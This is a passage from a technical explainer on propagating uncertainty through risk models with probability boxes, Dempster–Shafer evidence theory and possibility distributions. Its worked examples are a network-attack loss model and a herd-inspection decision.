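| limits and a mean of 40 | 50% | 37.5% |
| limits, a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20 | 31% | 14% |

The lowest chance is zero in every case. An analyst who knows both the mean and the median can combine the two p-boxes by taking the higher of the lower CDFs and the lower of the upper CDFs at each value. This method is always safe, although a formula that uses both facts at once may give a narrower p-box.

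P-boxes can also come from data. Ferson lists nine measurements recorded only as ranges, such as 3.5 to 6.4 and 4.5 to 4.9. Two of the nine ranges end below 5 and five begin below 5, so between two and five of the true values are below 5. Repeating this count at every value produces a p-box for the nine quantities. This p-box doesn't account for the chance that the nine measurements are a poor sample of a larger population. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) address this in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* by putting confidence limits around the observed CDF. These limits widen the p-box but hold only at a stated level of confidence.

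Ferson's tutorial applies these methods to people in Massachusetts and Connecticut who eat waterfowl contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The p-box for the number of meals a hunter eats per year is based on a minimum of 1, a maximum of 52, a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 10, estimated from only 23 observations. Meal size has a similar p-box, PCB concentration is a range, and body weight has an ordinary distribution. The output is the hunter's dose divided by the tolerable dose. Its mean is between 3.8 and 31, and its median is between 0.6 and 55. The average dose is therefore too high even at the lower bound, but the typical hunter's dose may or may not exceed the tolerable dose. Both conclusions depend on treating the mean and standard deviation from the 23 observations as exact.

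### From input boxes to an output box

A simulation draws one value for each input. With p-boxes, a program works with intervals instead:

1. Divide the probability scale from 0 to 1 into slices, such as 20 slices of width 0.05.
2. For each input, turn every slice into an interval. It starts where the upper CDF reaches the bottom of the slice and ends where the lower CDF reaches the top of the slice.
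3. Form every combination of one slice per input. Each combination is a cell, and the program finds the lowest and highest model outputs within it.
4. Give each cell a weight, which is the probability that the inputs fall in those slices. If the inputs are independent, the weight is the product of the slices' widths.
5. Add up the weights in order of the cells' lowest outputs to get the upper CDF of the result, and in order of their highest outputs to get the lower CDF.

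This example uses two inputs with two slices each. Suppose n lies between 10 and 100 with a median of 30, and d lies between $1 million and $10 million with a median of $3 million. The product n × d would be the damage if every attempt succeeded.

| | d from $1 million to $3 million | d from $3 million to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| n from 10 to 30 | $10 million to $90 million | $30 million to $300 million |
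| n from 30 to 100 | $30 million to $300 million | $90 million to $1 billion |

If n and d are independent, each cell has a weight of one quarter. Three cells include values above $100 million, but none lies entirely above it. The chance that n × d exceeds $100 million is therefore between 0 and 75%.

The company actually has only ranges for n and d, but it has independent log-uniform distributions for the three probabilities. n × d can be anything from $10 million to $1 billion, and p1 × p2 × p3 has a median of 0.0112, so the median loss lies between $0.11 million and $11 million. The same method gives the other results.

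| | All five factors log-uniform and independent | P-box | Ranges alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.12 million | $0.11 million to $11 million | $0.01 million to $125 million |
| Mean loss | $2.35 million | $0.15 million to $15 million | $0.01 million to $125 million |
| 95% quantile | $8.6 million | $0.43 million to $43 million | $0.01 million to $125 million |
| Chance that L exceeds $62.5 million | about 1 in 17,000 | 0 to 1 in 75 | 0 to 100% |

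The distributions for the three steps rule out a high chance of a loss above $62.5 million, which the ranges alone could not do. But the simulation's figure of 1 in 17,000 depended heavily on assumptions about n and d, and without them the chance could be more than 200 times as high.

This example is simple enough to calculate exactly. A program that slices the distributions would get a slightly wider answer, because it replaces each slice with the whole interval the slice covers. With 20 slices for each probability, the upper limit on the median loss is roughly 10% too high, and with 100 slices it is about 2% too high. The guarantee still holds with coarse slices, because slicing always makes the bounds wider, never narrower.

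### Changing the dependence changes only the weights

Iskandar points out in the 2026 paper on dependence that the slices, the cells and their lowest and highest outputs stay the same whatever the analyst assumes about dependence. Only the weights change. In the example with four cells, they could be:

| Dependence between n and d | Weight of the two cells where n and d are both low or both high | Weight of the two mixed cells | Chance that n × d exceeds $100 million |
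|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 1/4 each | 1/4 each | 0 to 75% |
| Gaussian copula with r = 0.5 | 1/3 each | 1/6 each | 0 to 67% |
| move together | 1/2 each | 0 | 0 to 50% |
| move in opposite directions | 0 | 1/2 each | 0 to 100% |
| unknown | anything from 0 to 1/2 each | the rest | 0 to 100% |

A copula C gives the probability that both inputs fall below chosen quantiles, so the program finds a cell's weight by subtraction. For a cell that runs from c1 to d1 on one input's probability scale and from c2 to d2 on the other's, the weight is

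C(d1, d2) − C(c1, d2) − C(d1, c2) + C(c1, c2)

If the dependence is unknown, so are the weights, but the weights of all the cells that share a slice must add up to that slice's width. The program searches for the weights that make the probability in question as high or as low as possible. This is a linear programming problem, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. With four cells, choosing one weight fixes the other three. Putting all the weight on the mixed cells gives the highest chance of exceeding $100 million, because both of those cells extend above that amount.

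Analysts often try to cover unknown dependence by varying a correlation from −1 to +1. Ferson warns that this understates the uncertainty, using the example of two quantities that are each uniform between 0 and 24. If they have a Gaussian copula, the chance that their sum is at least 36 rises from zero at a correlation of −1 to 25% at +1. With other forms of dependence, it can be as high as 50%. This happens if the two quantities are always in their upper halves together and, within those halves, one falls exactly as the other rises, so the sum is 36 half the time.

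The same issue affects the network attack. The table keeps n and d as ranges and keeps the log-uniform distribution for each step, but varies the dependence between the steps.

| Dependence between p1, p2 and p3 | Median loss | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| independent | $0.11 million to $11 million | $0.43 million to $43 million |
| move together | $0.11 million to $11 million | $0.98 million to $98 million |
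| unknown | $0.03 million to $37 million | $0.10 million to $111 million |

Assuming nothing about how the steps depend on each other raises the upper limit on the 95% quantile to nearly $125 million, the highest loss the ranges allow. The company therefore gains a lot by using any evidence it has about that dependence.

### The herd inspection study

Iskandar's 2026 paper tests these methods on a decision about imported animals. An inspector tests ten animals from a herd. If a diseased animal goes undetected, it may cause an expensive outbreak. If the tests detect one, the authorities destroy the herd, which also costs money. The output is the expected loss.

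The infection probability and the cost of an outbreak have p-boxes. The infection probability is between 0.0002 and 0.0032, with a median of 0.0016. Iskandar assumed this median because the limits alone would have given too little information. The outbreak cost is between 5 million and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million. The test's sensitivity (the chance that it detects an infected animal) and specificity (the chance that it clears a healthy one) have ordinary beta distributions with means of 0.85 and 0.90.

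Dividing each of the four inputs into 20 slices gives 160,000 cells. The program calculated the loss at all 16 corners of every cell, and these values include the true extremes as long as the loss is monotone within the cell. For comparison, Iskandar ran ordinary simulations with beta distributions in place of the two p-boxes. These simulations used a Gaussian copula wherever the p-box calculation left the dependence within a pair unknown.

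The table gives losses in millions for all eleven scenarios. The first three columns show the dependence used in the p-box calculation.

| Infection and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the two pairs | Median from simulation | Highest median from p-boxes | Highest chance of a loss above 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | independent | independent | 1.434 | 2.912 | 0.477 |
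| Gaussian | independent | independent | 1.454 | 2.856 | 0.464 |
| unknown | independent | independent | 1.425 | 3.024 | 0.502 |
| independent | Gaussian | independent | 1.393 | 2.912 | 0.475 |
| independent | unknown | independent | 1.409 | 2.940 | 0.475 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | independent | 1.410 | 2.884 | 0.463 |
| Gaussian | unknown | independent | 1.426 | 2.884 | 0.462 |
| unknown | Gaussian | independent | 1.378 | 3.024 | 0.500 |
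| unknown | unknown | independent | 1.432 | 2.968 | 0.500 |
| independent | Gaussian | unknown | 1.427 | 3.080 | 0.525 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian | 1.418 | 2.912 | 0.477 |

The lowest median loss was 0.308 million in every scenario, and the lowest chance of a loss above 3 million was zero. The simulations gave a median loss near 1.4 million whatever the dependence, but the p-boxes show that the same limits, mean and median are consistent with a median loss less than a quarter or more than twice that size.

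Leaving the dependence between the two pairs unknown, with everything else the same, raised the highest median from 2.912 to 3.080 million and the highest chance of a large loss from 0.475 to 0.525. These changes are small compared with the width of the bounds under independence, nearly all of which comes from the p-boxes for infection and outbreak cost. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Iskandar's conclusion that dependence assumptions materially affected the bounds. More data on infection and outbreak cost would probably help the inspector more than a better model of how they are related.

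Some of the smaller differences must be numerical error. Changing the dependence between sensitivity and specificity from Gaussian to unknown cannot narrow the bounds, since "unknown" includes the Gaussian case. Yet when the dependence between infection and outbreak cost was also unknown, this change lowered the highest median from 3.024 million to 2.968 million.

### Searching over parameters

Sometimes an analyst knows the shape of a distribution but only ranges for its parameters. *Imprecise probabilistic models of uncertainty*, a thesis chapter, gives the example of a day's rainfall that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and a mean between 9 and 11 millimetres. The chance of less than 8 millimetres of rain is then between 0.13%, if the mean is 11, and about 16%, if the mean is 9.

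Bruns, Paredis and Ferson (2006), in *Computational Methods for Decision Making Based on Imprecise Information*, call this a parameterised p-box. It contains only bell curves, while a general p-box with the same edges also contains every other CDF that fits between them. Analysts can propagate a parameterised p-box with two loops, as in the study of the radioactive waste store. Unlike in that study, the parameters have no distributions, so the outer loop only looks for the parameter values that give the lowest and highest results.

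Random sampling is a poor way to find those extremes. Suppose a model has five uncertain parameters and the highest result occurs when all five are at the top of their ranges. A uniform random draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in the top tenth of all five ranges, so 1,000 draws have only a 1% chance of including such a case. In *A Unifying Framework to Uncertainty Quantification of Polynomial Systems*, Crespo, Giesy and Kenny (2012) warn that analysts often can't run enough outer draws and therefore report too narrow a range.

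Bruns and colleagues replace the random outer loop with an optimisation program, which usually needs fewer simulations. Since an optimiser can miss the true extreme, they suggest restarting it from several points. Random variation between simulations also makes the extreme harder for the optimiser to find, so they reduce that variation by reusing the same random numbers in every inner loop. Too few runs in the inner loop cause a different error, which makes the range too wide. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has pushed upward, so on average it overstates the upper limit.

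Both versions require analysts to know how the inputs depend on each other. Analysts who don't know this can use slices and linear programmes, but these require a lot of computation as the number of inputs grows.

### The cost of many inputs

Slicing the network attack takes little computation. Using 20 slices for each step probability and one range each for n and d gives 8,000 cells. The loss rises with every factor, so each cell requires only two runs of the program.

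A model with 20 inputs, each divided into five slices, has 5^20 cells, or about 10^14. A computer that processed a million cells per second would need about three years. If the inputs are linked by a copula, calculating each cell's weight also requires evaluating the copula at 2^20 corners, about a million. If the dependence is unknown, the linear programme has one unknown weight for every cell. If the model is slow or not monotone, it may be difficult to find the lowest and highest outputs within even one cell.

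Sampling the cells avoids most of this work. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each input, cuts across the p-box at that height to get an interval, and finds the lowest and highest outputs over those intervals. As in Monte Carlo simulation, the number of draws needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of inputs. However, the bounds have sampling error, and drawing the random numbers requires knowing how the inputs depend on each other. Iskandar also suggests using a surrogate for a slow model and adding the surrogate's error to the output p-box.

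### Distributions that nobody intended

A general p-box contains every CDF that fits between its edges, including some that the analyst knows are impossible. Crespo and colleagues object to using p-boxes for quantities that are constant but unknown. Their example is the sum of a random quantity a, uniform between 0 and 1, and an unknown constant e in the same range. Adding a constant shifts the distribution of a without changing its spread, so the variance of the sum is exactly 1/12 for any value of e. But a p-box for e also allows e to vary at random and to depend on a. The variance could then be anything from zero, if e always equals 1 − a, to 7/12.

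Under either description, the mean of the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the chance that the sum exceeds 1.5 lies between 0 and 50%. The p-box gives wider bounds on results that depend on the spread.

In the network attack, n and d each have one true long-run value. For any fixed n × d, the 95% quantile of L is about 14 times the 5% quantile. The output p-box puts the 5% quantile between $0.03 million and $2.9 million and the 95% quantile between $0.43 million and $43 million. It therefore also allows a CDF that no fixed values of n and d could produce, with a 5% quantile of $0.03 million and a 95% quantile of $43 million, about 1,400 times as high. The limits on each quantile are correct separately, but to describe the spread of L, an analyst should plot curves for several values of n × d as well as the edges of the p-box.

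## How does Dempster–Shafer evidence theory carry uncertainty through a model?

Evidence theory describes a quantity by a list of sets of values, each with a share of the evidential support, whereas a p-box puts bounds on the quantity's CDF. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of belief in a 1976 book. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016), Shafer recalls the basic idea that someone facing several hypotheses might give part of their belief to single hypotheses and the rest only to groups of them.

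*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of a system that failed because of component A, B or C. An expert on A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that A was the cause, but knows nothing about the other two. The principle of indifference would give B and C 0.35 each. Evidence theory assigns 0.7 to "B or C" without dividing it between them, so the chance that B was the cause is anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

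### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m gives each set of values a number between 0 and 1. The masses add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. The mass on a set supports the claim that the truth lies somewhere in it, without favouring any part of it. For any statement A,

Bel(A) = the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside A

Pl(A) = the total mass of the sets that overlap A

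Belief, Bel(A), is the lower bound on the probability of an event A, and plausibility, Pl(A), is the upper bound. Plausibility equals 1 minus the belief that A is false. If every set with mass contains a single value, belief and plausibility are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

Suppose two equally trusted experts estimate p1 for the first step of the network attack. One puts it between 0.1 and 0.3 and the other between 0.2 and 0.5, so the analyst gives each range a mass of 0.5.

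| Statement about p1 | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| at most 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| more than 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| between 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The first expert's range lies entirely within "at most 0.3", which gives a belief of 0.5. The second expert's range lies only partly within it, so its mass counts only towards plausibility.

Sometimes the masses are frequencies. *Convergence Properties of an Interval Probabilistic Approach to System Reliability Estimation* (Joslyn and Kreinovich, 2004) describes reactor shells from three factories, where the analyst knows each factory's share of the shells but only a range for their thickness. The first step of the attack, however, has one true success rate, so the masses of 0.5 can only express trust in the experts. Ferson and colleagues object to averaging in such cases because it treats disagreement as variation in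 the world. A single range from 0.1 to 0.5 is safer because it contains the true rate if either expert is right, but the belief in "at most 0.3" is then zero. To justify a belief of 0.5, the analyst needs a reason, such as a track record, to think each expert's range has an even chance of being the right one.

### Pairing the sets

To carry this through a model, the analyst pairs every set for one input with every set for the next, multiplies their masses, and uses interval arithmetic to find the output range for each pair. If the experts give the same two ranges for p2, the product p1 × p2 has four pairs:

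| | p2 from 0.1 to 0.3 | p2 from 0.2 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.09, mass 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.15, mass 0.25 |
| p1 from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.15, mass 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.25, mass 0.25 |

Only the first cell lies entirely below 0.1, but all four overlap that range, so "at most 0.1" has a belief of 0.25 and a plausibility of 1. "More than 0.15" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.25. The mean lies between the average of the lower limits, 0.0225, and the average of the upper limits, 0.16.

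Joslyn and Kreinovich prove that belief and plausibility calculated in this way are the tightest bounds possible given the masses. Multiplying the masses assumes only that the range that applies to one input is independent of the range that applies to the other. Within a cell, the two values may depend on each other in any way.

Even that limited independence is doubtful here, because the same two experts judged both steps. An expert who underestimates attackers at one step may well do so at the next. If the expert who is right about p1 is always also right about p2, the two mixed cells get no mass and the other two get 0.5 each. The plausibility of "more than 0.15" then doubles to 0.5.

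The effect is larger for the whole attack. Suppose the experts give these ranges for all three steps, and the analyst has only ranges for n and d.

| | Independent masses | Same expert right about every step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $0.03 million to $64 million | $0.05 million to $76 million |
| Chance that L exceeds $62.5 million | 0 to 50% | 0 to 50% |
| Chance that L exceeds $80 million | 0 to 12.5% | 0 to 50% |

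With ranges alone, the chance of a loss above $62.5 million could be anything up to 100%. With trusted distributions for the three steps, it is at most about 1.3%. With two ranges per step, it is at most 50%.

### What the experts have to supply

Experts give a range and say how sure they are of it, without having to choose a distribution. The analyst assigns that confidence to the range as its mass and puts the remaining mass on the full range of possible values. If an expert is 90% sure that p1 is between 0.1 and 0.3, the analyst puts a mass of 0.9 on that range and 0.1 on the range from 0 to 1.

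This is a simple way to allow for overconfidence. In the ice sheet study, experts' 90% intervals contained the truth at most 60% of the time. If the analyst has only 60% confidence in the ranges for the network attack, each of the two ranges gets a mass of 0.3 and the range from 0 to 1 gets the remaining 0.4. The upper limit on each step's mean then rises from 0.4 to 0.64. If the masses are independent, the upper limit on the mean loss rises from $64 million to $262 million.

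When a question has a list of possible answers, the number of sets can become hard to manage. Three possible causes of a failure have seven non-empty subsets, and ten have 1,023. In practice, experts can judge only a few of these subsets.

### Converting to and from p-boxes

Any list of ranges with masses can be turned into a p-box. The upper CDF at a value x is the plausibility that the quantity is at most x, and the lower CDF is the belief that it is at most x. For p1, the upper CDF rises to 0.5 at 0.1 and to 1 at 0.2, while the lower CDF rises to 0.5 at 0.3 and to 1 at 0.5.

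To convert a p-box into masses on ranges, the analyst slices it as before and uses the height of each slice as the mass of its range. This reproduces the p-box exactly if its edges are steps and approximately if they are curves. A program that slices p-boxes and pairs the slices therefore does the same calculations as evidence theory.

The p-box doesn't record which lower limit goes with which upper limit, as Ferson and colleagues show with an example like this one. Masses of 0.5 each on the ranges 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3 give the same p-box as the two experts' ranges. But the belief that the value lies between 0.2 and 0.3 is now 0.5, while with the experts' ranges it was 0. A p-box also can't show a gap. If a lock either nearly always fails or nearly always holds, so that p1 is below 0.1 or above 0.9, the p-box is the same as for the full range from 0 to 1.

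Losing the information about how lower and upper limits pair up often doesn't affect the output. In the network attack, the lowest loss in each cell depends only on the lower limits of the factors, and the highest only on the upper limits. If the masses are independent, the bounds on the output's CDF are therefore the same however the limits pair up within each input.

The pairing can matter if the output both rises and falls as an input increases. Suppose the company's plans assume that p1 is 0.25, and the output is the size of the error in that assumption. With the ranges 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.3, the chance that the error is at most 0.05 is at least 50%. With the experts' ranges, that chance could be zero. Ferson and colleagues conjectured that p-boxes and evidence structures are essentially equivalent for risk analysis, but left the proof for later work.

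### Sampling a slow model

Interval arithmetic needs a formula, but some reactor models are programs that take days to run. Joslyn and Kreinovich study how to estimate belief and plausibility from whatever runs are available. The estimated belief that the output is acceptable is 1 minus the total mass of the cells in which at least one run gave an unacceptable output. The estimated plausibility is the total mass of the cells in which at least one run gave an acceptable output.

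A limited number of runs can overestimate belief and underestimate plausibility, but not the reverse, so any error makes the range between them too narrow, whereas coarse slicing of a p-box makes it too wide. For example, p1 × p2 can exceed 0.2 only in the last cell of the earlier table, so the plausibility of "more than 0.2" is 0.25. If runs are spread evenly over that cell, only about 6% of them exceed 0.2. Ten runs would miss this region more than half the time, and the analyst would then report a plausibility of zero. Because the output of this model rises with both inputs, the analyst can avoid the problem by running the two extreme corners of each cell.

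Joslyn and Kreinovich prove that, for a continuous model, the estimated belief becomes exact after enough runs, provided the runs eventually reach every part of the input space. The estimated plausibility may never become exact, because the model might give an acceptable output only at a single point that no run hits, so they slightly widen the definition of "acceptable".

A model with 100 inputs and two ranges for each has about 10^30 cells, or combinations of ranges. That is too many to evaluate, so one suggestion is to sample cells in proportion to their masses, as with p-boxes.

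### Dempster's rule

Propagation carries descriptions of different inputs through a model. Evidence theory also has rules for combining several descriptions of the same input, and these have caused far more controversy. The original one, Dempster's rule, combines two mass functions m1 and m2:

m(A) = [sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

K = sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all pairs that do not overlap

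K measures the conflict between the sources. Dividing by 1 − K discards the conflicting mass and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1.

If the analyst trusts both experts completely, instead of averaging their ranges for p1 as before, Dempster's rule puts all the mass on the overlap, 0.2 to 0.3. The belief that p1 is at most 0.3 is then 1, compared with 0.5 from averaging and 0 from the single wide range.

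An analyst who considers each expert only 80% reliable can put 0.8 on that expert's range and 0.2 on the range from 0 to 1. The rule then gives a mass of 0.64 to the overlap, 0.16 to each expert's own range and 0.04 to the full range. The belief in "at most 0.3" is 0.8.

The rule treats agreement as extra evidence. If both experts had given 0.1 to 0.3, the belief in that range would rise from 0.8 to 0.96. This is right only if their evidence is independent, and it is double counting if one expert copied the other. (For precise distributions, the rule amounts to logarithmic pooling with a weight of one for each expert, which has the same weakness.)

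Shafer intended Dempster's rule only for bodies of evidence with distinct uncertainties. In his example of a burglary, some clues suggest an inside job and others suggest a tall burglar. If an insider could have stood on a stool, the two sets of clues are connected, and the analyst has to include the stool among the possibilities before combining them.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 0.99 chance of concussion and a 0.01 chance of a tumour. They share only the tumour diagnosis, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict K is 0.9999, so the rule divides by 1 − K = 0.0001 and gives the tumour a mass of 1, or certainty, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the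 tumour one chance in a million.

Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, conclude that an analyst may combine two sources only if a single conflict-free set of records could have produced both. The doctors' evidence fails this test. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replies that the restriction comes from how Zadeh models the evidence, and that Dempster's rule still applies in a different model.

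Defenders of the rule argue that its conclusion follows from the premises, because each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero. If both doctors are fully reliable, only the tumour is left. Xu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, prove that the rule agrees with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, when all the mass is on single hypotheses. The agreement requires treating the first source as the starting probabilities and the second as a measure of how strongly new evidence favours each hypothesis. When the doctors' numbers are used this way, Bayes' rule also makes the tumour certain.

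Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the example is misleading as a model of two doctors. R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through this reply by assuming that at least one doctor is right, rather than that both are. Meningitis and concussion then each keep a plausibility of 0.99, while the tumour's falls to about 0.02. *DSmT*, a paper proposing a rival theory, argues that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* also attributes the problem to the rule itself, which can let one source determine the result.

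Other rules treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule moves the conflicting mass to the set of all possibilities, where it represents ignorance. Here are the belief and plausibility of each diagnosis under four rules:

| Rule | Meningitis | Tumour | Concussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yager's | 0 to 0.9999 | 0.0001 to 1 | 0 to 0.9999 |
| At least one doctor is right | 0 to 0.99 | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.99 |
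| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 |

Sentz and Ferson consider Dempster's rule justifiable when the sources are reliable and the conflict between them is small or irrelevant to the decision. As relevant conflict grows, they prefer something like Yager's rule. Defenders of Dempster's rule are right that Zadeh's premises imply a tumour, but a conflict of K = 0.9999 is a strong reason to doubt those premises, and the rule removes that conflict from the result. An analyst who uses the rule should therefore report K alongside the result.

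### Use in engineering

Sentz and Ferson wrote their survey for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and cited the theory's many engineering applications as one reason for choosing it. More recently, Kutej and Rass found that evidence-based methods suit epistemic uncertainty well but still see limited use in everyday risk management in many fields.

One application is deciding when to shut down a plant. Toshiyuki Inagaki devised a family of rules that includes Yager's and Dempster's, with a single parameter that sets how much of the conflict to discard. According to Sentz and Ferson, Inagaki showed how belief and plausibility change with this parameter, and what that implies for the choice of safety policy. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified way to set the parameter.

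Suppose one sensor gives a mass of 0.9 to "safe" and another gives 0.8 to "faulty", with the rest of each sensor's mass undecided.

| | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the plant is safe | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Belief that the plant is faulty | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Undecided | 0.07 | 0.74 |

If the operator shuts the plant down only when the belief in a fault exceeds 0.2, Dempster's rule leads to a shutdown and Yager's keeps the plant running. If the operator runs the plant only when the belief in safety exceeds 0.5, the results are reversed. Yager's rule preserves more information about the conflict, but it leads to the safer decision only under the second policy.

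## How can probabilities and possibility distributions be used in one calculation?

Suppose the company in the network attack example has enough records to trust the log-uniform distributions for every factor except the damage per attack, d. Its only source for d is one expert, who says "between $1 million and $10 million, most likely about $3 million". A p-box could represent this, but a possibility distribution is particularly well suited to an estimate that gives a range and a most likely value.

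### Possibility distributions

A possibility distribution π grades each value from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). The grades don't have to add up to 1, but at least one value must have a grade of 1. A high grade means that the value would not surprise the expert. The simplest choice for the expert's remark is a triangle, with d in millions of dollars:

π(d) = (d − 1)/2 for d between 1 and 3

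π(d) = (10 − d)/7 for d between 3 and 10

An α-cut is the set of values with a grade of at least α. For this triangle, the cut runs from 1 + 2α to 10 − 7α, so at level 0.5 it runs from 2 to 6.5. The cuts are nested and shrink from the whole range at level 0 to the single value 3 at level 1.

The possibility of a statement is the highest grade of any value that makes it true. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility that it is false. "More than $6.5 million" has a possibility of 0.5 and a necessity of 0, while "between $2 million and $6.5 million" has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.5. Analysts can read possibility and necessity as upper and lower probabilities, and each α-cut then contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α. Possibility and necessity are the same as plausibility and belief in evidence theory when the sets are nested.

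The expert did not state a 50% chance. Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, justify the triangle by pointing out that it covers every probability distribution between the two limits that has a single peak at the best guess. The uniform distribution, the flattest of these, has exactly half its probability between 2 and 6.5, and the others have at least half there. The justification fails if the distribution of damage has two peaks, for instance because attacks either do little damage or paralyse the company.

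A triangular probability distribution with the same shape is much more specific. It gives a 19% chance of damage above $6.5 million, while the possibility distribution gives only a range of 0 to 50% for that chance.

### The hybrid method

*Hybrid Approach for Addressing Uncertainty in Risk Assessments* (2003), by Dominique Guyonnet and colleagues, combines possibility distributions with Monte Carlo simulation:

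1. Draw a random value for each input that has a probability distribution.
2. Hold those values fixed, choose a level α and take the α-cut of every possibilistic input.
3. Find the lowest and highest outputs over those cuts. They are the ends of the output's α-cut.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other levels, such as 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Together the cuts form a possibility distribution for the output, also known as a fuzzy number.
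5. Return to step 1 and make a new draw.

This takes more computation than ordinary sampling. *Numerical Sensitivity and Efficiency in the Treatment of Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty* (2007) calculates that 100 draws and 21 levels require 2,100 interval calculations. In the network attack, each one is easy because the loss rises with d, so the program only has to evaluate the loss at the two ends of the cut.

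Here are three possible draws, with losses in millions of dollars. The second column is n × p1 × p2 × p3, and the first row uses the same four values as the earlier Monte Carlo draw.

| Draw | Successful attacks per year | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.5 | Loss at α = 1 | Possibility that L exceeds 5 | Necessity that L exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 to 4.6 | 0.93 to 3.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
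| 2 | 1 | 1 to 10 | 2 to 6.5 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 to 20 | 4 to 13 | 6 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the third draw, the top of the interval is above $5 million at every α level, so the possibility is 1. The bottom is above $5 million only when α exceeds 0.75, so the necessity is 0.25.

### From many fuzzy numbers to two probabilities

After thousands of draws, the analyst has thousands of fuzzy numbers to summarize. Baudrit, Dubois and Guyonnet (2006) use evidence theory to do this in *Joint propagation and exploitation of probabilistic and possibilistic information in risk assessment*. If the levels are evenly spaced, every interval from every draw gets the same mass. The belief that L exceeds $5 million is then the average of the necessities over all the draws, and the plausibility is the average of the possibilities.

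For the network attack, the chance of a loss above $5 million is between 3% and 23%. The mean loss is between $1.2 million and $3.9 million.

The 2003 method instead summarised the results as one fuzzy number. At each level, the analyst took the 5% quantile of the intervals' lower ends and the 95% quantile of their upper ends. In the network attack, the number of successful attacks per year has 5% and 95% quantiles of 0.063 and 1.98, so the fuzzy number has a grade of 1 from $0.19 million to $5.9 million. A loss above $5 million has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, so its probability could apparently be anything from 0 to 100%.

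Baudrit and colleagues attribute this exaggeration to confusing variability with imprecision. The company knows how often the number of successful attacks comes close to 1.98, but the final fuzzy number represents that value as fully possible and omits its low frequency. Averaging over the draws keeps the frequency information.

### One level for all the experts

The hybrid method uses the same α for every possibilistic input in each interval calculation. This has no effect in the example, where only d is possibilistic, but it matters when there are several such inputs. Baudrit and Dubois (2005), in *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation*, explain that a shared level assumes strong dependence between the sources of information, so that if one expert's narrow cut contains the true value, the other experts' narrow cuts do too. Within the cuts, the inputs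 may be related in any way.

A second method, independent random sets, draws a separate level for each possibilistic input in every run and assumes that the sources are independent. A third method, conservative random sets, assumes nothing about dependence and finds the widest bounds by linear programming, as with p-boxes.

To see the difference, suppose five experts each give a range for one factor and are 90% sure that its value lies in that range. Each possibility distribution has a grade of 1 inside the range and 0.1 outside. The table gives upper probabilities.

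| Event | One shared level | Independent levels | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one factor lies outside its range | 10% | 41% | 50% |
| all five factors lie outside their ranges | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |

With a shared level, the experts are either all right or all wrong. If they make unrelated mistakes, the hybrid method's 10% in the first row is too low, because the true chance could be 41%. If they all rely on the same mistaken report, the hybrid method is right about the second row, and independent random sets understate the chance by a factor of up to 10,000.

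So the hybrid method can fail to enclose the truth when a single wrong input is enough to cause the outcome, and independent random sets can fail when several inputs have to be wrong together. If the possibility distributions are right, independent random sets enclose the result of any ordinary simulation with independent inputs, but the hybrid method doesn't guarantee this. The difference may be small in practice. Dubois and Guyonnet cite a groundwater study in which the two methods gave very similar results.

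Multiplying the grades instead of using a shared level does not solve the problem. *Decentralised possibilistic inference with applications to target tracking* (2022) multiplies the grades of independently described quantities, so two values graded 0.5 have a joint grade of 0.25, where the hybrid method would give 0.5. But the possibility that at least one of the five factors lies outside its range would still be 0.1, because the other four can keep a grade of 1. The paper treats independence as a lack of connection between what an analyst knows about two quantities, which differs from independence between the quantities themselves.

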